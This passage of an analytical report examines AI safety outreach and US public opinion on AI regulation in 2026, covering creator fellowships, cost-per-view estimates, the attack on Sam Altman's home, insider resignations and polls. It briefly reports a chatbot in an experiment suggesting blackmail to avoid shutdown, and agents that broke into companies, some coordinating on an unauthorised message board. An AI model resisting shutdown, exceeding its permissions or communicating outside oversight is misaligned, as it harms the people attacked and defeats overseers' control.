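Campaigners also tried to train new creators. FLI had funded 30 video projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Its organisers claim in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first group made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, an average of about 27,000 each.

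Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp of the same name, which MIRI helped pay for. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley in July 2026 and had to post one short video a day or leave, though the videos did not have to be about AI. The organisers hoped that some fellows would become famous, care about the risk and speak about it to fans who trusted them. They were not trying to look respectable, and kept an obscene question about a cow on the application form after other people worried about AI begged them to remove it.

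### What a minute of attention costs

One of the bootcamp's organisers hoped to get more "views per dollar" than advertising would. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, had already tried to calculate something similar. They estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel, multiplied by three weights and divided by the cost:

minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ dollars spent

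The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for viewers with more influence. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1, where −1 means the opposite of the message the donor wants. Costs include the value of unpaid work, and advertising revenue is subtracted from them.

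Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good channels produce about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. They translate this into 2.5 to 5 hours, which is misleading because nobody spent those hours watching. Their comparisons with other ways of buying attention have the same problem, since most of those figures are unweighted:

| Method | Minutes per dollar | Weighted? |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 | No |
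| Super Bowl advert | 8 | No |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Robert Miles's channel | 32 | No |
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300 | Yes |

The figure for Miles comes from dividing their estimates of 31.6 million minutes and $1 million in costs. On those numbers, his videos cost about a quarter as much per minute as advertising. The rest of his apparent advantage comes from the weights, above all an audience weight of 12, which they justify by the number of people in AI safety who named him first when asked about YouTubers. Three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. These answers are a reasonable argument for valuing his audience highly, but a donor can't use them to determine whether the weight should be 3 or 30.

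The basic data were also in dispute. One creator on the list said Chen and Abramovitch had undercounted viewing time for his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch refused to lower the costs because the creator had left out weeks of unpaid work. The creator also objected to their assumption that people watch a third of each podcast, since his own most popular podcasts averaged 12%. They had credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views, the total for FLI's whole channel, but by his count the podcast had about a million. The ranking is not much use for deciding whom to fund when estimates for the same channel can differ by a factor of 20.

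Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless advertised its programme with a figure of 120 minutes per dollar, which it called "two hours of attention".

### Why views do not measure persuasion

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and the video got ten million views. The new title made more people curious but could not make the video's argument more convincing, and some viewers may have left after a minute feeling tricked.

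Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who profits from anxiety over AI, points out that a widely repeated blackmail rate of 96% came from a scenario in which the researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative. Short videos and headlines that repeated the number usually left out this condition. A viewer who later learns about it could become more sceptical of the next warning.

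View counts also include people who took away a different message, or none. The most-watched video from the July bootcamp was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend. Another fellow's video got more than six million views by debunking claims about how much water data centres use, so its viewers mainly learned that a common complaint about AI was exaggerated. Both videos would raise the bootcamp's views per dollar.

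*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Chen and Abramovitch, argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act. Commercial advertisers have a similar problem. *As Is Measurement Landscape in the Creator Economy* (2026), from the advertising trade body IAB, says companies judge creators mainly by each platform's own statistics and cannot connect them to real results. A sponsor such as ControlAI could measure results better, and fairly cheaply, by recruiting a few thousand *SciShow* viewers, sending a random half of them the sponsored episode and the rest another one, and asking everybody a month later what they thought and whether they had contacted a politician.

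### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an outer gate on fire. According to the Associated Press report in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the authorities accuse a 20-year-old Texan of the attack and say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The authorities also say he was carrying a document that contained a warning of "impending extinction" and threats against AI executives.

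Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to WTOP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis, and called the case a "property crime, at best" in WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over a shot fired near the house two days after the fire.

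Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as ambiguous.

Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". His accusation has some basis, since a blog in the accused man's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a great many people have read the book or heard its argument, and one troubled reader is little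 evidence of how it affects the others. The case does show that campaigners who say everyone will die have to consider beforehand that some listeners may take this as a reason for violence, because condemning violence afterwards is too late.

### Coalition and tone

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published later that month, drew a different lesson. It said the attack may have been "a foreseeable consequence" of experts sounding the alarm before they had built a broad movement in which frightened people could do something useful. ("Normies" are ordinary people.) A protest in San Francisco in March had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs full of insider jokes. After the attack, Instagram users cheered the firebombing.

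The facts of the case don't fit this explanation well. The accused had found a lawful campaign two years earlier and talked to its members, so he did not lack an outlet. A few enthusiastic comments are also weak evidence of what most people outside Silicon Valley think.

Transformer's wider argument, which does not depend on the attack, was that experts working behind closed doors had left a gap that industry lobbyists and populists were filling. People were already angry about jobs, surveillance, deepfakes and data centres, and the women and low-paid workers most affected had little presence in AI safety. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, said people's attention to such problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". He thought both sets of worries had the same cause, a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. John Sherman, a former television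 producer who runs the AI Risk Network, said his main concern was extinction but campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination".

Anton Leicht still expected a broad movement to lose sight of extinction, and warned that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, are often poor policy. He thought the field's best assets were its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. McCoy called this "anti-politics" and argued that Congress would pass something about AI anyway, and that organised groups would decide what was in it.

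Sherman's career supports part of Leicht's warning. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want the companies shut down. A plain-spoken outsider can reach people whom researchers can't, but a respectable organisation that hires one has to answer for what they say in public.

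Some critics wanted the field to give up more control. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored at the July bootcamp, thought its organisers could persuade only people who already agreed with them, because their story had no moral argument and nobody to blame. The organisers had picked fellows with varied politics and told them they could even argue against the risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. An opera singer among the fellows went to a protest in July and felt "the ick", saying "this makes us very dunkable". Her embarrassment resembles the old fear of ridicule, but it was prompted by her own side's placards rather than by newspaper illustrations.

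### Warnings from inside the companies

The year's largest audiences came from events that no campaign had planned. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

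On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at Anthropic for about four months, resigned and posted on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reported that the post had more than 170 million views by late September, nearly 100 times as many as ControlAI's *SciShow* episode. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

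Many people in the industry also supported an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter called on the American government to lead the creation of an international regulator that would deliberately slow AI development, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling, the news agency ANI reported.

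The view count for Coxon's post is as hard to interpret as any video's, but this time some consequences were visible. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the insiders' fears, collects other examples in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room with questions. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though only to 22nd of 39 issues. The resignation, the letter and the essay came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

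### Doubts about the insiders

Coxon's story soon became a dispute about public relations. RedState, a conservative outlet, repeated a report by the news site Pirate Wires that a communications firm called DEY., which works with MIRI and represents Yudkowsky, had been booking interviews for Coxon. Pirate Wires had obtained an email and cited two unnamed people who said the firm was actively working with him. The email was dated 9 September, the day after his post, so it does not show that the firm planned the resignation or the post. It is harder to reconcile with his statement to Fox News that same day that he had not worked with third parties at all. Whether the firm helped him has no bearing on whether his warning was correct, but a whistleblower's influence depends heavily on seeming to act alone.

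Some people suspect more generally that companies advertise danger to make their products look powerful. Huxiu notes that Anthropic warned of a dangerous threshold in AI's abilities on the same page that listed prices for access to the model. Mowshowitz answers that companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to promote the idea, and that the most worried people keep resigning so they can talk. This argument defends Coxon well, who left before his Anthropic shares vested (though he still holds shares in OpenAI), but it is weaker for a chief executive whose proposals would also slow his competitors.

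The insiders are also not a representative sample of experts. The Washington Post story reported in April, before the Hugging Face attack, that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Some of them may have changed their minds since. But the people who resign or sign letters are those with the strongest views, so we can't infer from their number what most of their colleagues think.

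### Experts and the public as one audience

Public outreach has sometimes also been the quickest way to reach officials. In 2026 a junior researcher addressed the public, and officials heard about it from the news and from worried constituents. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had become concerned by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI had planned for general readers. The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, by contrast, kept journalists out so that researchers could talk candidly.

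This does not prove that the early strategy was wrong. For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities and government. Journalists listened to insiders in 2026 because of those jobs. A campaigner could reasonably say that the experts-first approach produced the messengers and the incidents gave them examples to cite. A critic could answer that the same approach helped create the danger, since Transformer credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI.

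ControlAI shows that one organisation can pursue both strategies at once. It sponsored YouTube videos and also gained the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. In June one of its advisers, the former defence secretary Des Browne, argued for banning superintelligence in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do so, which ControlAI had written.

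Activists also kept using robots in their campaigns, although the Hugging Face attackers were software. In September, about 30 robots chanted for regulation outside a ministry in Warsaw, in a protest largely about jobs. A clip popular with another campaign, Pull the Plug, shows a humanoid robot "shooting" a person with a fake gun during a role-play. IBTimes UK found that people commenting on it mostly expressed alarm and unease, and some expressed hopelessness. Those reactions fit fear better than ridicule, but people who comment on a campaign's video are hardly typical viewers, and those who found it silly may have scrolled past.

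### The parties and the White House

Sanders and Casar introduced their own bill in early September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders presented it as a way to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", combining a populist complaint with the classic fear of losing control. Leicht had predicted that such a coalition would push extinction aside, but this bill made it prominent. The bill had not become law, however, and lawmakers often drop the most ambitious part of a proposal to get the rest passed.

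The alliances crossed party lines, but neither party was united. Sanders, an independent who works with the Democrats, shared the stage with Steve Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded mandatory safeguards and testing. But Sanders complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and Mowshowitz noticed that the lawmakers now hurrying to learn about the subject were mostly Democrats.

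Some conservative media treated the bill as a left-wing plot. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) compared fear of AI to "the global warming craze" and linked the bill to British socialism. It relied on the writer Sayer Ji, who had claimed that the American bill was drafted in London. Ji corrected this in November in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), explaining that ControlAI had written the British bill and only consulted on the American one. People who feared polarisation had expected such attacks, although Bannon's presence means the issue does not fit neatly into the usual political camps.

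Insiders' warnings prompted a response from the White House, but President Trump opposed binding rules. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and he promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

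Supporters of the industry were also paying for publicity. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a group tied to the Leading the Future network. Marketing agencies reportedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video to praise American AI and warn about China, with scripts that worked the message into content about cooking or childcare. In November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China* identified more than 80 influencers whom industry-friendly campaigns had probably paid, mostly without disclosure. Some of their posts attacked "AI doomers". Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, so it has a side in the dispute, but it published its data. OpenAI had by then distanced itself from Leading the Future, according to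 Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the network's backers.

Someone may have been doing the same on the other side. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in September that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to tell her viewers that AI would destroy humanity, with a script that specified how frightened she should look. She refused, and the firm would not name its client. American viewers have little protection against either kind of video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal rule requires influencers to disclose payments for political support, and only a few states have one.

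## Public opinion and support for regulating AI

Most Americans wanted stricter regulation of AI even before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and support has grown only modestly since. The share who call AI a priority grew much faster that autumn, though far more people still name the cost of living. Many of the percentages that campaigners quote depend heavily on how the pollster phrased the question.

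### How many people fear extinction

Three national polls from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how many Americans see AI as a threat to human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62% said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But only 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

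The questions set different thresholds. "Could potentially" covers almost any probability above zero, and Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. The 38% is close to the 33% who called the risk high. About a third of Americans therefore seem seriously worried about extinction, and roughly another third think it is possible. This fits a September poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

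People worry more about other dangers. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Even after the summer's incidents with AI agents, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

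Some people still think about AI through films. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said "People relate to that", and added that he could do nothing to control AI. This is only one man's response, but he did not use the film to laugh at the danger, as advocates of respectability-first outreach had feared people would. His resignation better fits Sandman's warning that people tend to ignore dangers they feel unable to affect.

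### Two ways to ask about a pause

In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with the proposal, Common Dreams reported. Later that month Quinnipiac offered adults four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while another 47% wanted them to slow down.

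Both questions describe a halt that ends once a safety condition is met, yet one version got more than twice as much support. The answer options probably explain most of the gap. Someone who wants to slow AI down, and can only agree or disagree with a pause, has to decide which answer is closer. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group would agree to a pause, along with about four-fifths of the "slow down" group, support would reach the level that Data for Progress found:

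30 + 0.8 × 47 ≈ 68%

Other differences may have contributed. Likely voters may have different views from adults overall, and the bill combined the pause with a new regulator and a ban on superintelligence, so some people may have agreed because they liked one of the other parts.

Earlier polls follow the same pattern. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop or slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

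A campaigner can therefore say truthfully that most Americans would accept a pause, but saying that most want one would be misleading, because they tend to choose a milder policy when a pollster offers one. MIRI's goal, a worldwide halt with no end date, goes further than the policies in either question.

Pollsters can also include the usual argument against slowing down, that China would get ahead, in the question. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults a similar question between 17 and 20 September 2026. Safe and responsible development mattered more to 73%, and keeping a lead over other countries mattered more to 23% (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety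 hits new high*).

The argument about China persuades surprisingly few people, at least in this form. But it is easy to agree with "safely and responsibly", and neither question included the ways caution might harm a voter personally, such as a delayed medical treatment or a smaller pension.

### Polls from groups with a stake

Advocacy groups commissioned several of the polls that campaigners cite. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents had little apparent reason to say no.

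Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) is a clearer case of leading wording. It asked whether people could use AI dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The examples steer respondents towards yes, and 63% gave that answer. Perhaps more surprisingly, 17% still said no and 20% were unsure.

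A good way to check a sponsored poll is to compare it with a similar question from a pollster that has no stake in the answer, or the opposite stake. The institute also found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and other polls support this finding. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% favored keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if progress slowed, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group. Gallup's partner in that survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to help the United States compete in technology, so if it had a preference, it was probably for a lower number.

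Polls from the AI industry need the same check. If a company asked whether Washington should tie the hands of American firms while China races ahead, it would probably find much less support for regulation, but the result would be about as informative as the one from the question on blackmail.

### Support compared with salience

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in early October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure for support is in line with other polls. When people picked the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 21% included AI, level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

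Respondents could make five choices, so a question that allowed only one would almost certainly give a much smaller number than 21%. In late October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

Questions about a single issue give a very different impression. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in exit polls for the November elections. People who have just been asked about data centres can easily say the issue matters, because they don't have to rank anything else lower.

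Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. CBS News concludes from this that the opposition benefited Democrats, but Democrats were already more hostile to data centres, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had changed their vote.

### Why a large majority can lose

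A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to consider how many voters would change their vote over an issue, which can be a tiny fraction of those with an opinion. Suppose a district's 100,000 voters divide as in Navigator's poll, with 66,000 wanting more regulation and 12,000 wanting less, and that 2% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over it (both percentages are invented). Supporting regulation would win 1,320 votes and lose 1,200. The margin of 54,000 people in favor of regulation would produce a gain of only 120 votes, which an opponent with rich donors could easily overcome.

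Gun control is the best-known American example of broad public support failing to produce a law. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers, but an amendment to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but they were better organised and more likely to vote on that issue alone.

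Support for regulating AI is also vague. Balara notes that voters who wanted a careful approach agreed little on who should oversee it. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts outside government and industry, a third included a new federal agency, 21% an international organisation and 21% the AI companies themselves. If the public wants "more regulation", a politician can satisfy some people with a weak law, or with a voluntary agreement like the one six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

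Many voters apparently want independent experts to make the decisions about AI. A mass campaign could therefore end up demanding more power for the same experts whom respectability-first advocates were already trying to win over, which complicates the argument over whether to approach experts or the public first.

Distrust of government may be a further obstacle. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing or banning it. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing someone's trust would change their policy views. But if a campaign persuades people both that AI is dangerous and that politicians serve the AI industry, the second message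 might reduce the support for regulation that the first one builds.

### Differences between the parties

People who feared polarisation expected publicity to divide Democrats and Republicans over AI safety. By late 2026 the parties differed in how strongly they felt, but majorities of both still wanted regulation:

| Poll | Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Supports stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
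| Navigator, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Supports limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% |

The AP-NORC figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Respondents agreed across party lines that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. They disagreed more about competing with other countries and about environmental harm. This is a problem for campaigners who want a broad coalition, because adding environmental complaints might attract some Democrats but put off some Republicans, while keeping AI under human control appeals to both parties.

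Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. By contrast, almost every voter can guess where each party stands on climate change or abortion.

It is harder to tell whether the parties are moving apart. In the 2025 Gallup survey cited by Public Citizen, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to maintain safety rules even if that slowed development, a gap of nine points. The gaps on regulation in the table are 13 and 19 points. But the two 2026 polls asked about adding to regulation, which is harder for people who dislike government to support than maintaining rules. Testing for a trend would require asking the same question over several years and reporting the results by party.

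Researchers have run such a test on local politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out in between. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI changed as follows:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
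|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16 in a year when AI got far more public attention than before. Even if only 150 Republicans had answered each survey, the margin of error on their 25-point rise would be about 11 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that publicity about AI doesn't automatically polarise people. But it covers only one year, during which neither party's leaders had made AI a test of party loyalty.

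That has started to change. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people follow their own party's leaders once an issue becomes polarised. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes binding rules. Yet a majority of Republican voters supported stricter regulation in October 2026, which suggests that they were not simply following him. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of them said that his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. Voters may take more than a few weeks to adopt their leader's position, so the next year or two will be a better test.

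### Officials, experts and voters

The survey of local officials is also relevant to the original dispute, since respectability-first advocates wanted to reach people like these. In the two surveys combined, 72% thought rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, but 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and only 30% felt adequately informed. Briefing them therefore seems worthwhile. However, 57% thought they were unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years, and local officials such as township supervisors have little influence over how companies train their largest models.

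The officials worried mostly about surveillance (83% expected it to increase), misinformation and insecure data. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do. An advocate who meets a Republican official may therefore need to spend less time arguing that AI is dangerous and more time explaining why a new rule would work.

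The results are weak evidence about Congress, because federal legislators have more staff, face more lobbyists and depend more on national donors. They may also privately accept the case for regulation but see no advantage in acting on it, in which case another expert briefing would achieve little.

AI experts may be less alarmed than the public. Most experts rejected claims of imminent danger, according to an April Washington Post story, while 62% of voters in October thought AI could get out of control. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since an expert can doubt that the danger is imminent and still think AI could get out of control.

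### Before and after July 2026

In the debates that began in 2023, some people predicted that frightening incidents would change public opinion where arguments had failed. July 2026 provided a test, when the public learned that AI agents had attacked real companies. Several pollsters had asked the same questions beforehand:

| Question | Before the incidents | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
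| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same as after (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| The US should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |
| The government should regulate AI more (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is one of the top five priorities (Navigator) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October 2026) |

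The prediction was mostly wrong about beliefs. The share of voters who thought AI could threaten humanity's future hardly changed, even though a great deal had happened to support the idea. Americans had turned against AI before the agents did anything. The share expecting more harm than good had risen by 11 points in the year to March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and then stopped rising. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a survey from that spring in which the fear of AI harming politics ranked third among the fears tested, just behind another world war.

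Support for regulation rose by six points. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on that change is about four points, so the increase is probably real but may be small. Reuters reported a "new high" in September, when 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. A three-point rise between two polls of that size could easily be due to chance.

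Salience is the exception, since it tripled in ten months. This fits Ruthenis's distinction between changing people's beliefs and changing how much weight they give to beliefs they already have. It also fits the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, where people have to think of AI unprompted. Campaigners spent years trying to convince the public that AI was dangerous, but that may have been easier than getting people to give the belief more weight.

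It is unclear from the timing whether the July attack caused the rise. In August, after the attack had become public, only 11% of Americans named AI as a priority, four points more than in December. The share rose another ten points over the next two months, when detailed reports on the attack came out, Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. Warnings from insiders fit these dates better than the attack alone, though people may also have needed a few weeks to absorb a complicated story about software.

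National polls have no control group, so they can't separate these causes. Candidates were also campaigning on AI data centres at the time, electricity bills were rising near some of the centres, and safety groups were buying advertisements. Any of these could have led someone to list AI as a priority without thinking about rogue agents.

Researchers could get closer to an answer if a survey happened to be under way when the next incident became public. They could compare responses from the day before with responses from the day after, since little else would have changed. That would measure only the immediate reaction, but a campaign needs to know whether people still care at the next election.

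The incidents were also fairly mild compared with what some people had in mind in 2023. The agents broke into computers, but most Americans suffered no noticeable harm. An accident that killed people or shut down a power grid might change beliefs as well as priorities, so the poll results don't rule out the stronger version of the prediction.

### Whether public opinion has changed a law

The best candidate for a case where public opinion changed AI policy is the Senate's lopsided 2025 vote against a ban on state AI laws. If Leicht is right that senators saw the public opposition as spontaneous, it helped defeat a proposal that parts of the industry wanted. But state officials and prominent conservatives had also objected, so ordinary voters weren't the only cause. The opponents were also blocking a new law, which is usually much easier than passing one.

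Broad public support had not been enough to produce federal AI safety legislation by October 2026. CNA reported that month that Congress had so far failed to agree on any legislation limiting the technology, although Quinnipiac had just found 86% support for mandatory standards. The companies' agreement with the White House stated no consequences for a company that broke it. However, the issue's salience had only started to climb two months earlier, and legislators rarely pass a major law that fast.

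States have passed more AI laws. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, of which 14 became law, on subjects such as faked political advertisements and police use of AI. They also mention that the city of Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington's state law. In that case, officials learned from other officials without needing a mass movement, much as supporters of the experts-first strategy would expect.

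Data centres may offer a clearer test of voters' influence. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate from Ohio in November, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, both made them central to their campaigns, according to CBS News. If they now push for limits that the industry opposes, pressure from voters will be a plausible reason. But a law that keeps a noisy data centre out of one neighbourhood could still let the company train the same model elsewhere.
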